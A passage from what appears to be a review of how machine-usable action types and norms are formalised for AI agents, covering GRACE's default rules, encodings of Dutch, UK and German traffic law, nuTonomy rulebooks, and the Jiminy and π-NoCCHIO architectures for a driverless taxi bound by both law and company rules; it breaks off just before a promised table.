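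Ramírez Abarca and Broersen object that the logic can't express this condition without an infinite list of axioms. They also object that, in the theory, agents can never be unsure which action they are performing and can't know anything beyond what they themselves bring about, such as what another agent is choosing at the same moment. *Doing without action types* presents a standard stit logic with knowledge that reproduces the analyses of ability without any types. A logician can therefore eliminate action types, much like Ross's legal terms, though a designer may still want to keep them.

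### From facts to permitted types in GRACE

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) gives action types a larger role. GRACE is designed to contain AI agents of almost any kind. It separates reasoning about what an agent may do from reasoning about how it can best reach its goals, and uses action types to connect the two.

A *macro action* is a sequence in which primitive actions, such as dialling a number, alternate with states of the environment, written s₀a₁s₁a₂ and so on. A *macro action type* is a decidable predicate over macro actions, which means that an algorithm can determine whether any given macro action belongs to the type. "Protect the patient's data" is one such type. Its members may have little in common physically, since a carefully vague message and silence both protect the data. Jahn and colleagues propose writing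 the types as formulas in a temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens always, eventually or before something else.

They accept Davidson's view of actions and add that moral rules mostly concern descriptions such as "committing murder", not "moving one's finger". A macro action, however, includes the surroundings as well as the movement. Anything the designer leaves out of the states, such as an expired permit, can't affect the action's type.

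GRACE's Moral Module works out the permitted types from *default rules*, an idea from Horty's work on reasons. Under a default rule, a certain kind of fact is a reason for a certain type of action, though a stronger reason can override it. The module picks out the relevant facts from an observation, uses them to fill in the rules, finds conflicting conclusions and discards the weaker ones using a priority order. It passes the remaining types to a second module, which chooses a primitive action that serves the agent's goals.

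The worked example is TherapAI, an imaginary therapy chatbot that starts with a rule to protect sensitive data and a higher-ranked rule to follow a patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to a park to hurt themselves. The module classifies the location as sensitive, so the data rule applies, and the only permitted action type is to protect the location. The chatbot can't call for useful help without revealing the location, so it does nothing. An overseer, called the Moral Advisor, then objects that the chatbot should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The module adds this as a third rule and ranks it above the data rule.

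A second message repeats the first and asks the chatbot not to intervene, so all three rules now apply. Reporting the risk outranks protecting the data, but it isn't ranked against following the patient's wishes, because the rule about wishes was not part of the earlier correction. Both action types remain permitted, and the module that pursues the chatbot's goals selects one. In the example it selects calling for help, but the rules would also have allowed the chatbot to stay silent. This is a serious weakness when a life is at stake, and it arises because the system learns from corrections that each rank only the rules that applied in one case.

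Another module, the Guard, blocks any proposed action that doesn't fit a permitted type, such as a call to a number that isn't an emergency line.

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, who developed a forerunner of GRACE, set out Horty's test for which rules survive. Any set of default rules is a *scenario*. Relative to a scenario, a rule can have these properties:

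- It is *triggered* if its condition follows from the facts and the scenario's conclusions.
- It is *conflicted* if the facts and the scenario's conclusions imply the opposite of its own conclusion.
- It is *defeated* if a triggered rule of higher priority has a conclusion that, given the facts, rules out its own.
- It is *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is *proper* if it contains exactly the rules that are binding relative to it. Suppose a taxi has stopped beside a hydrant and has two rules. Rule L is to leave if it is near a hydrant and nobody is boarding. Rule W is to wait if a rider has ordered the taxi but hasn't arrived. Both conditions hold, but the taxi can't both leave and wait.

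| Scenario | Binding if L outranks W | Proper? | Binding without a ranking | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | L | No | L and W | No |
| L | L | Yes | L | Yes |
| W | None | No | W | Yes |
| L and W | None | No | None | No |

With the ranking, the taxi has to leave. Without it, there are two proper scenarios. The agent Baum and colleagues describe picks one at random, whereas GRACE passes both action types on to the module that pursues the agent's goals. In a taxi company's car, that module would presumably favour the customer, so a missing priority would lead to an unstated decision in the company's favour.

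Jahn and colleagues say that their method extends to law, organisational policy and cultural convention, but they don't work out such a case. They leave full evaluation to later work, including how much the rules reduce performance and how reliably agents follow them. Smaller prototypes exist for language models and for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built the first reason-based agent of this kind and tested it in a simulated world, where it delivers packages across a narrow bridge from which people sometimes fall into the water. In initial tests, the agent learned reasons from feedback and acted on the duties it inferred, but the tests also revealed limits of the design.

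### Why one command is hard to classify

Decidability means only that an algorithm can determine whether a completed macro action was parking. But the agent has to choose its next primitive action before the rest of the sequence exists.

Baum and colleagues treat an action type as the set of all action sequences that would realise it from the current state. The next action conforms to the type if it is the first step of at least one of these sequences. In one version of the bridge world, a person is drowning and another stands on the bridge, blocking the agent's way. A rescue has to begin with a step onto the bridge, while waiting allows every action except that step. The two sets of first steps don't overlap, so the program can detect that the duties conflict.

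This works only if someone has supplied the correct first steps for every action type in every state. Baum and colleagues assume these steps are given and call learning them a challenge for future work. A designer could list them for a small grid but could hardly do so for a city street.

The test is also too lenient for some duties. Suppose the taxi has to leave the hydrant, but the type sets no deadline. Standing still for one more second is the first step of a sequence that ends with leaving, so it passes. It passes again a second later, so the taxi could stay there forever without failing.

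Classification is harder still when an action's type depends on chance. Suppose a taxi brakes beside a hydrant because someone who looks like its rider is walking towards it. If that person gets in, the taxi has made a momentary passenger stop, but if the person walks past, it may have been standing unlawfully. The braking command is the same in both cases. Jahn and colleagues suggest that the agent could estimate the probability that an action will lead to a permitted type, but somebody has to set the threshold. If the estimates are accurate, a threshold of 90 per cent keeps failures to at most one halt in ten, but it also makes the taxi drive past anyone it considers only 80 per cent likely to get in.

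A decidable predicate also has to be more precise than the law. Texas law doesn't specify how many seconds a "momentary" stop beside a hydrant may last, so the designer has to choose a number, such as 30, which then becomes part of the action type.

### The kerb with one function per setting

Macro actions allow a more exact statement of the example of the taxi at the kerb. Let *h* be the taxi's halt together with the relevant states around it. Each setting *j* has a classification function *c*ⱼ, which takes *h* and returns the set of that setting's action types that *h* falls under. It returns a set because, in Texas, a halt can be both standing and parking, or neither.

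The input must include more than the taxi's movement, because identical movements can belong to different action types, and a function always gives the same output for the same input.

| What *h* contains | Texas law | New York law | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rider is climbing in | No type | No type | Pick-up |
| A rider has ordered the taxi, but nobody is at the door | Unclear | Standing and parking, apparently | Pick-up |
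| The empty taxi is waiting for remote advice, with no rider due | Standing and parking | Standing and parking | Waiting for advice |

Social custom would also have a function, but with no statute to translate, a designer would have to estimate it from how people react. The designer must also decide how to handle the "unclear" entry, because a running program has to return something. A cautious designer could have the program return both possible answers and allow the halt only if it would be lawful under both.

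Each setting also has a set *F*ⱼ(*h*) of types that it forbids in the circumstances. It permits *h* if *c*ⱼ(*h*) and *F*ⱼ(*h*) have no type in common. Suppose the law forbids standing at this kerb and the company forbids nothing there. The company then permits a taxi to wait there for advice, but the law does not. The functions show this conflict but do not determine which setting should prevail. That is a task for architectures that deal with several sets of rules, such as Jiminy and π-NoCCHIO.

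### Where to put the context

A designer can encode the difference between two settings in the definitions of the action types, in a separate layer of constitutive rules, or in the conditions and priorities of the regulative rules. All three can produce the same driving, but they differ in how much the designer has to change later.

Suppose a self-driving car is subject to eight prohibitions on standing or parking, each with an exception for passengers getting in or out. It drives into a neighbouring state that has the same prohibitions but allows the exception only while someone is at the door. Meanwhile, the company cuts the longest wait for a rider from five minutes to three.

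When context is part of the action type's definition, each type is a single predicate that maps a sequence of states directly to a legal term. The prohibitions can then be short, such as "no parking beside a hydrant". For use across the border, the designer has to rewrite the definitions of standing and parking, because both contain the passenger exception, but can keep the eight prohibitions unchanged. If the engineers trained a network to recognise parking instead of writing a formula, they have to retrain or replace the network.

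If the definition of a pick-up includes the company's limit on waiting time, a new limit changes the definition. This can also distort the company's records. Once four-minute waits no longer count as pick-ups, the average pick-up becomes shorter even if no rider arrives any sooner.

Context can go in a separate layer of constitutive rules. The program first describes the halt in terms its sensors can check, such as an open door or a person at the kerb. A constitutive rule then determines which halts count as passenger stops in the current state, and the rules for standing and parking refer to that category. Crossing the border requires changing only the rule for passenger stops, and the company's new limit requires changing only the rule for what counts as a pick-up.

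Wiles shows what happens without this layer. A January 2024 version of GPT-4, asked to formalise "Every man is obliged to run", wrote a rule that labelled whoever it applied to as a man instead of checking whether they were one. The code worked, but Wiles notes that because the classification is built into the rules, a change in who counts as a man requires editing every rule that mentions men.

A program can also repair the layer. King's software looks for the smallest additions, deletions and changes to counts-as rules that would make an institution comply with the rules above it. A taxi company could use a similar search when a state law makes its waiting policy unlawful. King also treats rule changes as institutional facts, as when a vote counts as enacting a law. Likewise, a manager's message about three-minute waits would change the fleet's policy only if the company's own rules counted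 it as a policy change.

A designer can put the context in the conditions and priorities of the regulative rules. The action types can then be as plain as "stay" and "leave", and a rule might require the car to leave if a hydrant is near and nobody is boarding. GRACE puts much of the context there, as do *rulebooks*, which rank a car's driving rules by priority. When the car crosses the border, the designer has to edit eight conditions, and if they miss one, the car will follow the old law at some kerbs and the new law at others.

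Default rules allow a shorter version, in which a single rule outranks the prohibitions and lets the car stay while a passenger boards. The designer then makes one edit for the border, but also has to check the ranking, because the passenger rule should outrank the ban on standing beside a hydrant but not the ban on stopping on a railway track. For the new company limit, the designer has to edit every condition that mentions the old one.

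This arrangement works best when a policy changes priorities. If the company decides that a taxi waiting for a rider must move when it is blocking a bus, the designer can add a rule about buses and rank it above the rule about waiting. In the other two arrangements, the designer would have to redefine a pick-up so that it no longer counts as one when a bus arrives, even though the rider is still on the way and the company still regards the trip as booked.

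| Change | Context in the type's definition | Context in constitutive rules | Context in each rule's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new state narrows the passenger exception | Two definitions | One rule | Eight conditions |
| The company cuts the longest wait | The definition of a pick-up | One rule | Every condition with the old limit |
| The company puts buses before waiting riders | The definition of a pick-up | The rule for what counts as a pick-up | One new rule and its priority |
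| The new state changes the distance from a hydrant | One prohibition | One prohibition | One prohibition |

A mixed design seems best, with type definitions kept close to what the sensors can measure, legal and company categories put in constitutive rules, and priorities used for conflicts between duties. GRACE already combines these approaches to some extent, because its rule about sensitive data can apply only after something has classified a patient's location as sensitive. That step has no rule list of its own, so changing what counts as sensitive would mean changing how the module reads messages.

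A constitutive layer saves a lot of work if the laws of neighbouring states differ mainly in what counts as parking, but almost none if they differ mainly in distances and speeds, as in the last row of the table.

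## Attempts to write traffic law in terms a car can use

The work saved by a separate layer of constitutive rules depends on what real traffic codes contain. Researchers have tried to encode several of these codes, and each attempt tests whether a programmer can define legal action types, such as overtaking or giving way, for a machine. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive set of formalised traffic rules in the literature. Some later projects cover hundreds of rules, but they often assume that another program has already identified what the car is doing.

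### The structure of Dutch traffic law

*On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (Prakken, 2017) describes Dutch traffic law as a fairly easy case for a programmer. Most of the rules are concrete because strangers have to coordinate quickly on the road. The rules are also fairly few, seldom change, and hardly ever mention a driver's state of mind.

Traffic law also includes rules for resolving many of the conflicts within it. Traffic signs take priority over general rules, temporary signs over permanent ones, and a police officer's instructions over all of these. In 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court filled a gap in the statutes by holding that the duty to give way during "special" manoeuvres, such as reversing or changing lanes, overrides all other priority rules. A program therefore has to classify a movement as special or ordinary before it can work out who goes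 first.

Prakken uses three rules to show how to encode such priorities. Drivers must keep to the rightmost lane, they need not do so in a motorway traffic jam, and they must obey an officer. A program can store the rules with a ranking or convert them into rules that list their own exceptions. The first rule then becomes "keep to the rightmost lane unless you are in a motorway jam or an officer indicates otherwise". He prefers explicit exceptions for cars that don't reason about the law while driving, because an engineer can then link a behaviour, such as choosing the fastest lane in a jam, to a specific rule.

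Engineers could design the car so that it can't break traffic rules, program it to reason about them, or train it on examples. Prakken argues that all three approaches need a formal statement of the law, since engineers must check even a trained car against one.

However, his example leaves "in a traffic jam" undefined. It shows that logic can handle the ranking of the rules, but the constitutive rules still have to be supplied separately. Some of these are hard to write in terms of the car's own motion. Police in California stopped a Google car that was doing 24 miles an hour in a 35 zone with a queue of traffic behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 for safety, but the police regarded the car as impeding traffic, an action type that depends on what happens to other people.

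### Programs that need the category first

*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022) describes RoTRA, the Rules of the Road Advisor, a program that a car can consult while driving. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher analysed all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code and wrote 313 rules in the logic programming language Prolog. They left out rules that don't concern driverless cars, such as the advice against tinted glasses, and split others into several parts.

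The car sends RoTRA three things:

- a context, which is either "standard" or "emergency"
- a set of beliefs, such as that the light ahead is red
- a set of intentions, such as approaching the light

A rule applies if its context matches and the car has reported every belief and intention that the rule lists. RoTRA returns the actions from all applicable rules. It labels each action "must" if the Highway Code gives it legal backing and "should" if the Code only recommends it. One query about a red light took about a thousandth of a second on a desktop computer.

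The Highway Code requires headlights when visibility is "seriously reduced", generally meaning that the driver can't see for more than 100 metres. RoTRA represents this condition as a single belief, `visibilitySeriouslyReduced`, without the 100-metre figure. Suppose one manufacturer sets the threshold at 100 metres and another at 80, and both cars enter fog with 90 metres of visibility. The first car reports reduced visibility, so under RoTRA it should turn its fog lights on. If the second reports clear visibility, it must turn them off. Collenette and colleagues assume that the car and the program share a vocabulary, but manufacturers can still define the same term differently.

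Collenette and colleagues also ran a small driving test in a simulated grid of roads. One agent followed all of RoTRA's advice, while another, which they called "morally bankrupt", followed only the actions marked "must". Both obeyed traffic lights and overtook a slow car safely, but the second agent then stayed in the overtaking lane, and in another scenario it made a right turn in front of oncoming traffic. They would have failed the second agent. RoTRA's "must" actions include showing consideration for others, but nobody had defined consideration, so an agent could be programmed to obey that instruction and still cut across traffic.

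### The reason for a movement

Whether a movement is an offence can depend on why the driver makes it. *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sartor and Wyner, 2025), from a group at Swansea University, therefore adds reasons to the description of a movement. It models the Highway Code's rules for junctions and represents the car as having beliefs, an intended action and a *justification*, such as taking a patient to hospital. Its rules are in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program translates into Prolog.

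The sample code shows how easily a programmer can leave out an action type. The Highway Code advises drivers to give way to pedestrians crossing a road "into which or from which you are turning". The sample rule checks only whether the vehicle is at a junction and whether a pedestrian is crossing or waiting to cross. Without a check for turning, it would also require a car going straight ahead to give way to someone waiting at the corner of a side road. One more condition would fix this, but the programmer would then have to define "turning".

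In the sample code, a vehicle must stop at a stop sign unless it is an emergency vehicle or has a justification. As written, the code accepts any justification, so being late for a meeting would lift the duty to stop just as a medical emergency would. Sartor and Wyner call the system a proof of concept and rely on a separate program, the validator, to evaluate the justification afterwards.

The car also has a budget of penalty points and a number for its willingness to take risks. When it decides to break a rule, the code subtracts the penalty from the budget and reduces the risk number by the same proportion. A car with 12 points and a risk number of 0.8 that breaks a three-point rule drops to 9 points and 0.6. The fourth such violation brings both numbers to zero. This treats a fine as a price. Some human drivers may see fines that way, but it is a questionable policy for a fleet, since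 the company could pay for more violations.

*Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) analyses what it means for a car to violate a rule. It uses a monitor, which resembles a traffic camera, and a validator, which resembles a police officer or judge. The monitor records a *potential violation* if the light is red and the vehicle hasn't stopped. The validator then checks whether the rules allowed that vehicle to enter the junction. If so, the violation is *mitigated*; otherwise, it is *punishable*.

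In one example, a car and an ambulance both run a red light. The monitor records the same potential violation for each, because it can detect only brute facts. The validator also has each vehicle's type, so it classifies the car's violation as punishable and the ambulance's as mitigated.

"Mitigated violation" is a misleading name for what the ambulance did, because the rules permitted it to enter and so it arguably violated nothing. By contrast, a driver who speeds because of a medical emergency may have broken the rule but have a good excuse. Sartor and colleagues mention such drivers, but their code tests only for permission and would classify the speeding as punishable unless someone added an exception. A regulator counting violations would want to exclude the ambulance but might well want to include the driver.

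### Overtaking in temporal logic

To define an action type fully, a programmer has to connect it to measurements. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, did this for overtaking on German motorways. They define it by four moments, which have the following times in their test case:

| Moment | What happens | Time in the test case |
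|---|---|---|
| t₁ | The car first touches the line between the lanes | 0.8 seconds |
| t₂ | The whole car is in the left lane | 1.8 seconds |
| t₃ | The car touches the line again | 7.3 seconds |
| t₄ | The whole car is back in the right lane | 8.4 seconds |

The car is overtaking from t₁ until t₄. German law forbids drivers to endanger anyone behind them when they move left to overtake. Rizaldi and colleagues express this in linear temporal logic, in which G means "at every moment":

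G(begin-overtaking → safe-distance-to-rear)

"Begin-overtaking" is true between t₁ and t₂. Whenever it is true, the formula requires the car to have a safe distance to the vehicle behind it in the left lane. A proof checked by a theorem prover shows that the software detects these moments as the formal definition specifies, but it can't show that the definition matches German law.

Another rule requires the driver to return to the right lane "as soon as possible". Rizaldi and colleagues' formula requires the car to start returning exactly when it is safe. The test car failed this rule because it didn't return at the first safe moment. It passed a weaker version that only forbids returning when it is unsafe, but a car that stays in the left lane forever would pass that version too. They note that other temporal logics could allow a certain number of seconds for the return, though someone would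 have to choose the number.

Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll (2019), in *From Specifications to Behavior*, define overtaking by relative position instead. In their version, a car overtakes on the right if it starts behind another vehicle, moves to its right and then gets in front of it. Overtaking on the left is the mirror image. The two definitions disagree about some common movements:

| What the car does | Defined by lanes | Defined by position |
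|---|---|---|
| Enters the left lane, passes a van and returns | Overtaking | Overtaking |
| Enters the left lane and returns, with nobody to pass | Overtaking | Not overtaking |
| Pulls out beside a van, fails to get by and drops back | Overtaking | Not overtaking |
| Passes a cyclist while partly over the line | Not overtaking | Overtaking |

Texas law counts attempts as passing, so it classifies the failed attempt the same way the lane definition does. For the cyclist, the position definition seems closer to what most people mean by overtaking. A programmer could reasonably use the lane definition for duties to traffic behind and the position definition for duties to the vehicle in front.

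The lane definition also depends on what the car does later. If the car passes the van and stays in the left lane, the software discards t₁ and t₂ and records no overtaking. This works for a recorded drive or a complete planned path, the uses Rizaldi and colleagues have in mind. But if a car changes its plan halfway through, the classification of its first movement may change too.

### Moving one threshold

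Suppose a car two metres wide pulls out to pass a tractor, and at most 1.7 metres of its width cross the line before it returns. Another car is 15 metres behind it in the left lane, and both are travelling at 16.7 metres per second, or about 60 kilometres an hour. If the two cars can brake equally hard and the driver behind needs one second to react, the formula that Rizaldi and colleagues use requires a gap of more than 16.7 metres, so the 15-metre gap is too short.

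Whether the car broke the rule depends on how much of it has to cross the line before it counts as being in the left lane:

| Width that must cross | Overtaking? | Result under the rule about traffic behind |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 metres, as in the published definition | No | No violation |
| 1.8 metres | No | No violation |
| 1.6 metres | Yes | Violation |
| 1.0 metre | Yes | Violation |

The path is identical in every row. With the higher thresholds, the car never counts as overtaking, so the rule doesn't apply and the short gap doesn't matter. Lowering the threshold from 1.8 to 1.6 metres makes the same path an unlawful overtaking. At that threshold, an error of 15 centimetres in the car's estimate of its position could reverse the result.

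The programmer could avoid the problem by writing a rule that doesn't mention overtaking and requires a safe gap whenever the car touches the line. That rule would protect the driver behind, but a car that briefly drifted onto the line without a safe gap would also break it.

*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) takes this more physical approach to passing on the right. Its rule forbids a car to drive faster than a vehicle alongside it in a lane to its left, with a few exceptions, and doesn't use the category of overtaking. One exception applies if the vehicle on the left is in a queue and the car on the right is less than 20 kilometres an hour faster. A vehicle is in a queue if at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane are driving at 60 kilometres an hour or less.

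A car may therefore drive at 75 beside a queue moving at 58. If the queue speeds up to 62, driving at 75 becomes unlawful, because the vehicles on the car's left no longer count as a queue. Changing the 60 or the 20 would change which speeds are lawful, but not whether the car is passing someone.

In recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways, about 99 per cent complied with the formalized rule on passing on the right, 78 per cent kept to the speed limits and 63 per cent kept a safe distance. Only 37 per cent obeyed every rule tested. Many people do speed and follow too closely, so low compliance doesn't show that the formulas are wrong, and a developer can't check a legal definition just by seeing whether ordinary drivers satisfy it. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) later extended the approach to junctions.

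Writing these formulas by hand takes legal and technical skill, and some researchers have turned to language models. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of the field, cites TR2MTL, a 2024 system that uses a language model to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic, the logic Maierhofer and colleagues use. The survey also cites a 2024 system in which a language model looks up regulations to help the car decide what to do. Accuracy figures for such translations need careful reading, because a model could turn "do not endanger following traffic when overtaking" into exactly the formula above and be scored as fully correct without defining "overtaking" or "safe distance". A harder test would run the translated rule on borderline paths, such as the one past the tractor, and compare the results with lawyers' judgments.

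### Rulebooks

A car sometimes has to break one rule to satisfy another, and a formula that is only true or false doesn't help it choose the least bad option. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method that nuTonomy, a self-driving car developer, used in its cars. In a *rulebook*, each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance. An outcome includes the paths of everyone on the road. For a speed limit, the score might be the number of seconds the car spends above it.

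The rules can come from law, ethics, local driving culture or the company's own preferences. The designer ranks some rules above others but doesn't have to rank every pair. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule on which *x* scores worse, *x* scores better on a higher-ranked rule.

In one of their examples, a stationary vehicle partly blocks the lane, and the car has four possible paths:

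| Path | Blocked? | Crosses the lane line? | Too close to the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay behind the vehicle | Yes | No | Yes |
| B: squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
| C: go around it | No | Yes | No |
| D: go around it by a longer path | No | Yes | No |

The rule against being blocked ranks highest and the preference for short paths ranks lowest. The rules about the lane line and clearance are in between, and neither outranks the other. Path A is therefore the worst, and C beats D because it is shorter. B and C can't be compared, since each does better on one of the two middle rules. If the designer ranks the lane line above clearance, the car squeezes past. If the designer ranks clearance higher, it goes around.

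Censi and colleagues allow three operations on a rulebook. *Refinement* adds a priority between two rules, *aggregation* combines rules of equal rank into one, and *augmentation* adds a new rule below all the others. They prove that none of these can reverse a strict preference already in the rulebook. A country could therefore publish a basic rulebook, and a company could add its comfort rules at the bottom without overriding it. The guarantee doesn't cover a new law that has to outrank existing rules, because augmentation only adds rules at the bottom.

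The nuTonomy cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. The company's researchers estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They want public debate and national regulation to settle the priorities among rules that concern safety and liability, and crowd judgements could help set others.

A rulebook ranks outcomes and doesn't reclassify actions. Moving a rule up or down the ranking never changes how an outcome scores on it. The scoring functions do all the classifying, as one simulation shows. A car travelling at 9.5 metres per second suddenly detects two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. It needs about 13 metres to stop, so it can't avoid a collision. With a single rule against collisions, the car swerves into the opposite lane,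 because the longer path gives it more room to brake. The designers then split the rule in two and ranked collisions that are the car's fault as worse than those caused by someone else. With this change, the car stays in its lane and collides at a higher speed.

The ranking could have this effect only because somebody had written a function to determine which collisions are the car's fault. Likewise, if the law and a company classify a taxi's stop beside a hydrant differently, each classification needs its own scoring function, and the rulebook can then rank one above the other.

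### Terms that resist definition

Drivers in the UK must drive with due care and attention, which is hard to define as a list of measurements. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021) describes a "semantic normative gap" between the rules for manufacturers, which are fairly easy to formalise, and those for drivers. Judging when to brake, for example, takes knowledge of the physical and social world. If engineers formalise only the easy rules, a car can meet all of them and still drive carelessly.

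Dutch court decisions show how much a driver may need to know to meet this duty. In one case Prakken reports, the court remarked that cyclists without lights are not unusual in a large city like Amsterdam. Drivers also have to anticipate mistakes by pedestrians and cyclists, especially children under 14. A careful speed therefore depends partly on who is likely to be nearby and what they tend to do.

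One approach is to use defeasible rules, which hold unless an exception applies. According to Collenette and colleagues, Bhuiyan and colleagues encoded the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, in a defeasible logic and had experts interpret simulated cases. These logics work well for known exceptions, such as an officer's signal. But as Prakken points out, they can't handle a new exception until someone programs it in specific terms, and they don't define "danger".

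Another response is to define the vague term by a more precise one that can be calculated from measurements. German courts allow an overtaking driver to make the car behind slow down if it can do so safely. Rizaldi and colleagues therefore replace "endangered" with a safe distance, calculated from speed, braking power and reaction time. This makes the rule testable, but the result depends heavily on the values chosen. For two cars travelling one behind the other at 30 metres per second, the braking values and 0.3-second reaction time that Maierhofer and colleagues used give a safe distance of about 11 metres. If the reaction time is one second instead, the distance is about 32 metres.

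When a statute doesn't define a term, engineers can at least record how they interpreted it. Salem, Haber and colleagues (2022), in *Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge*, discuss the word "recognisably", which German traffic law applies to pedestrians who are crossing but doesn't define. They suggest that experts could base an interpretation on court rulings, and they propose a method for tracing each formal rule back to its source. If a court later disagrees with the interpretation, the engineers can find the rule they have to change.

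Prakken argues that a car only needs a policy that keeps it within the law, not the full legal meaning of a vague term. Industry, government and perhaps insurers could develop that policy together. A company that isn't sure how much room a cyclist needs, for example, can choose a distance that any court would accept. This is the most practical of the replies, and it works well when extra caution has few drawbacks. It works less well when the law also punishes too much caution, as the slow Google car showed. People then have to decide how to balance safety against the flow of traffic, and courts may still review the result.

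When a car has no driver, a better definition of the driver's action can't settle who takes on the driver's legal duties. UK law, for example, makes the driver responsible for children's seat belts, and McLachlan and colleagues ask who should inherit that duty. The legislature has to choose between options such as requiring the car to stay still until every child is buckled in and making an adult passenger responsible.

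## Simulated agents that answer to both the law and a company

Most attempts to encode traffic law give the car one set of rules. A driverless taxi has to follow at least two, traffic law and its company's rules. A few research groups have designed agents that consult several sets of rules and resolve conflicts between them, but have tested these designs only on invented cases and in small simulated worlds.

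### Jiminy's stored points of view

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) proposed an adviser for autonomous agents, named after Pinocchio's conscience. Jiminy uses *stakeholder models*, stored sets of rules that each represent one party, such as the manufacturer, the user or the law. It relies on these models because the agent may have less than a second to decide, which is too short to ask the parties themselves.

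One example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. Under the family's rules, this counts as bad behaviour, and the house should alert the parents but not the police. Under the law, it counts as illegal behaviour, and the house should alert the police. These two constitutive rules classify the same act differently, which gives the house opposite duties. The manufacturer's rules require the house to obey the law but forbid it to report customers unless the law requires a report.

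Jiminy turns such rules into *arguments*, each made up of a conclusion and the facts and rules that support it, and records which arguments attack which. In the smart home, some arguments support calling the police and others oppose it. Liao and colleagues choose between the two sides by ranking the values behind the arguments, with legality first and health last. Each side's arguments rest on several values, so the program also needs a way to compare groups of values. No stakeholder chose this method, but it can decide whether the house calls the police. If the program compares each side's highest value, legality wins and the house calls the police. If it compares the lowest, the sides tie, because both include health.

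In a later version, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, settle conflicts in three steps:

1. The program checks how the stakeholders' arguments bear on one another, since this may already resolve the conflict. In the smart home, a claim that the marijuana is medicine fails if the sensors show otherwise.
2. It combines the stakeholders' rules, which may support conclusions that no single model supports. For instance, the manufacturer's ban on reporting customers has an exception for reports the law requires, but only the law's model contains the rule that requires one.
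3. If the conflict remains, it uses rules about the context to decide which stakeholder has priority.

*The Jiminy Advisor* describes the steps more abstractly as adding arguments, adding attacks between arguments, and revising attacks. The third step matters most to a taxi company, because it could give the company priority in some places and the law priority in others. Whoever writes those priority rules has more influence than any of the stakeholders.

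In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) points out two weaknesses in this design. Jiminy selects the permitted actions before the agent moves and doesn't learn from the results, so a taxi could lawfully turn into a street where it can't lawfully stop anywhere. The models also stay inside the machine, where other parties could read them, so a company has an incentive to leave out its more sensitive rules.

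### Learning which actions lead to violations

A reinforcement learning agent learns to estimate how much reward each action will lead to in the long run. Neufeld's *norm-guided* version also learns to estimate how many violations each action will lead to. It considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations and chooses the one with the highest expected reward.

In an example from Alcaraz, a taxi has a customer waiting at the roadside and a parking spot nearby. The speed limit is 50 kilometres an hour.

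| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi discards the first and last actions and drives to the parking spot at 50. Alcaraz also describes a tolerant version, which keeps every action whose number of violations is within a set margin of the lowest. With a margin of one violation, all four actions pass, and the taxi stops on the road.

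A designer could instead subtract a fine from the reward for each violation. Alcaraz advises against this because, if rewards have no upper limit, the agent may find one large enough to make a violation worthwhile. Sartor and Wyner's car, which has a budget of penalty points, trades violations for other gains in this way.

### When a stop on the road is a violation

Alcaraz's own architecture, π-NoCCHIO, combines this learner with a judge that uses stakeholder models. After each action, the designer's code reduces the agent's new situation to a list of facts for the judge. Each stakeholder model applies its own constitutive rules, which turn only some of these facts into arguments.

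The judge considers one regulative rule, or *norm*, at a time. It pools the arguments about that norm from all the models and accepts every argument that nothing attacks. It then rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The norm is itself one of the arguments, and the agent has committed a violation only if the norm is accepted and the agent failed to comply with it.

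The thesis's main example is a driverless taxi with one model for the taxi company and one for law enforcement. One norm forbids speeding and the other forbids stopping on the road. The two models treat different facts as relevant:

| Fact | Company's model | Law enforcement's model |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is a taxi | Excuses stopping on the road | Not used |
| The taxi is off duty | Cancels the taxi excuse | Not used |
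| There are very few cars around | Excuses speeding | Not used |
| A car park within 40 metres has at least 10 free spaces | Not used | Cancels the taxi excuse |
| The taxi is on a highway | Not used | Cancels the taxi excuse |
| The taxi is in a city | Not used | Cancels the excuse for speeding |

At 16:23, during its working hours, the taxi is standing still on a city road beside an almost empty car park. It isn't speeding, so it complies with the first norm. In the company's model, being a taxi excuses the vehicle from the second norm. The law's model contains an argument that attacks this excuse, which is that there is parking nearby. No other argument attacks that one, so the excuse fails, the norm still applies, and the judge records a violation.

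The same procedure gives other verdicts when the facts change or when one of the models is missing. In every row below, the taxi has stopped on the road:

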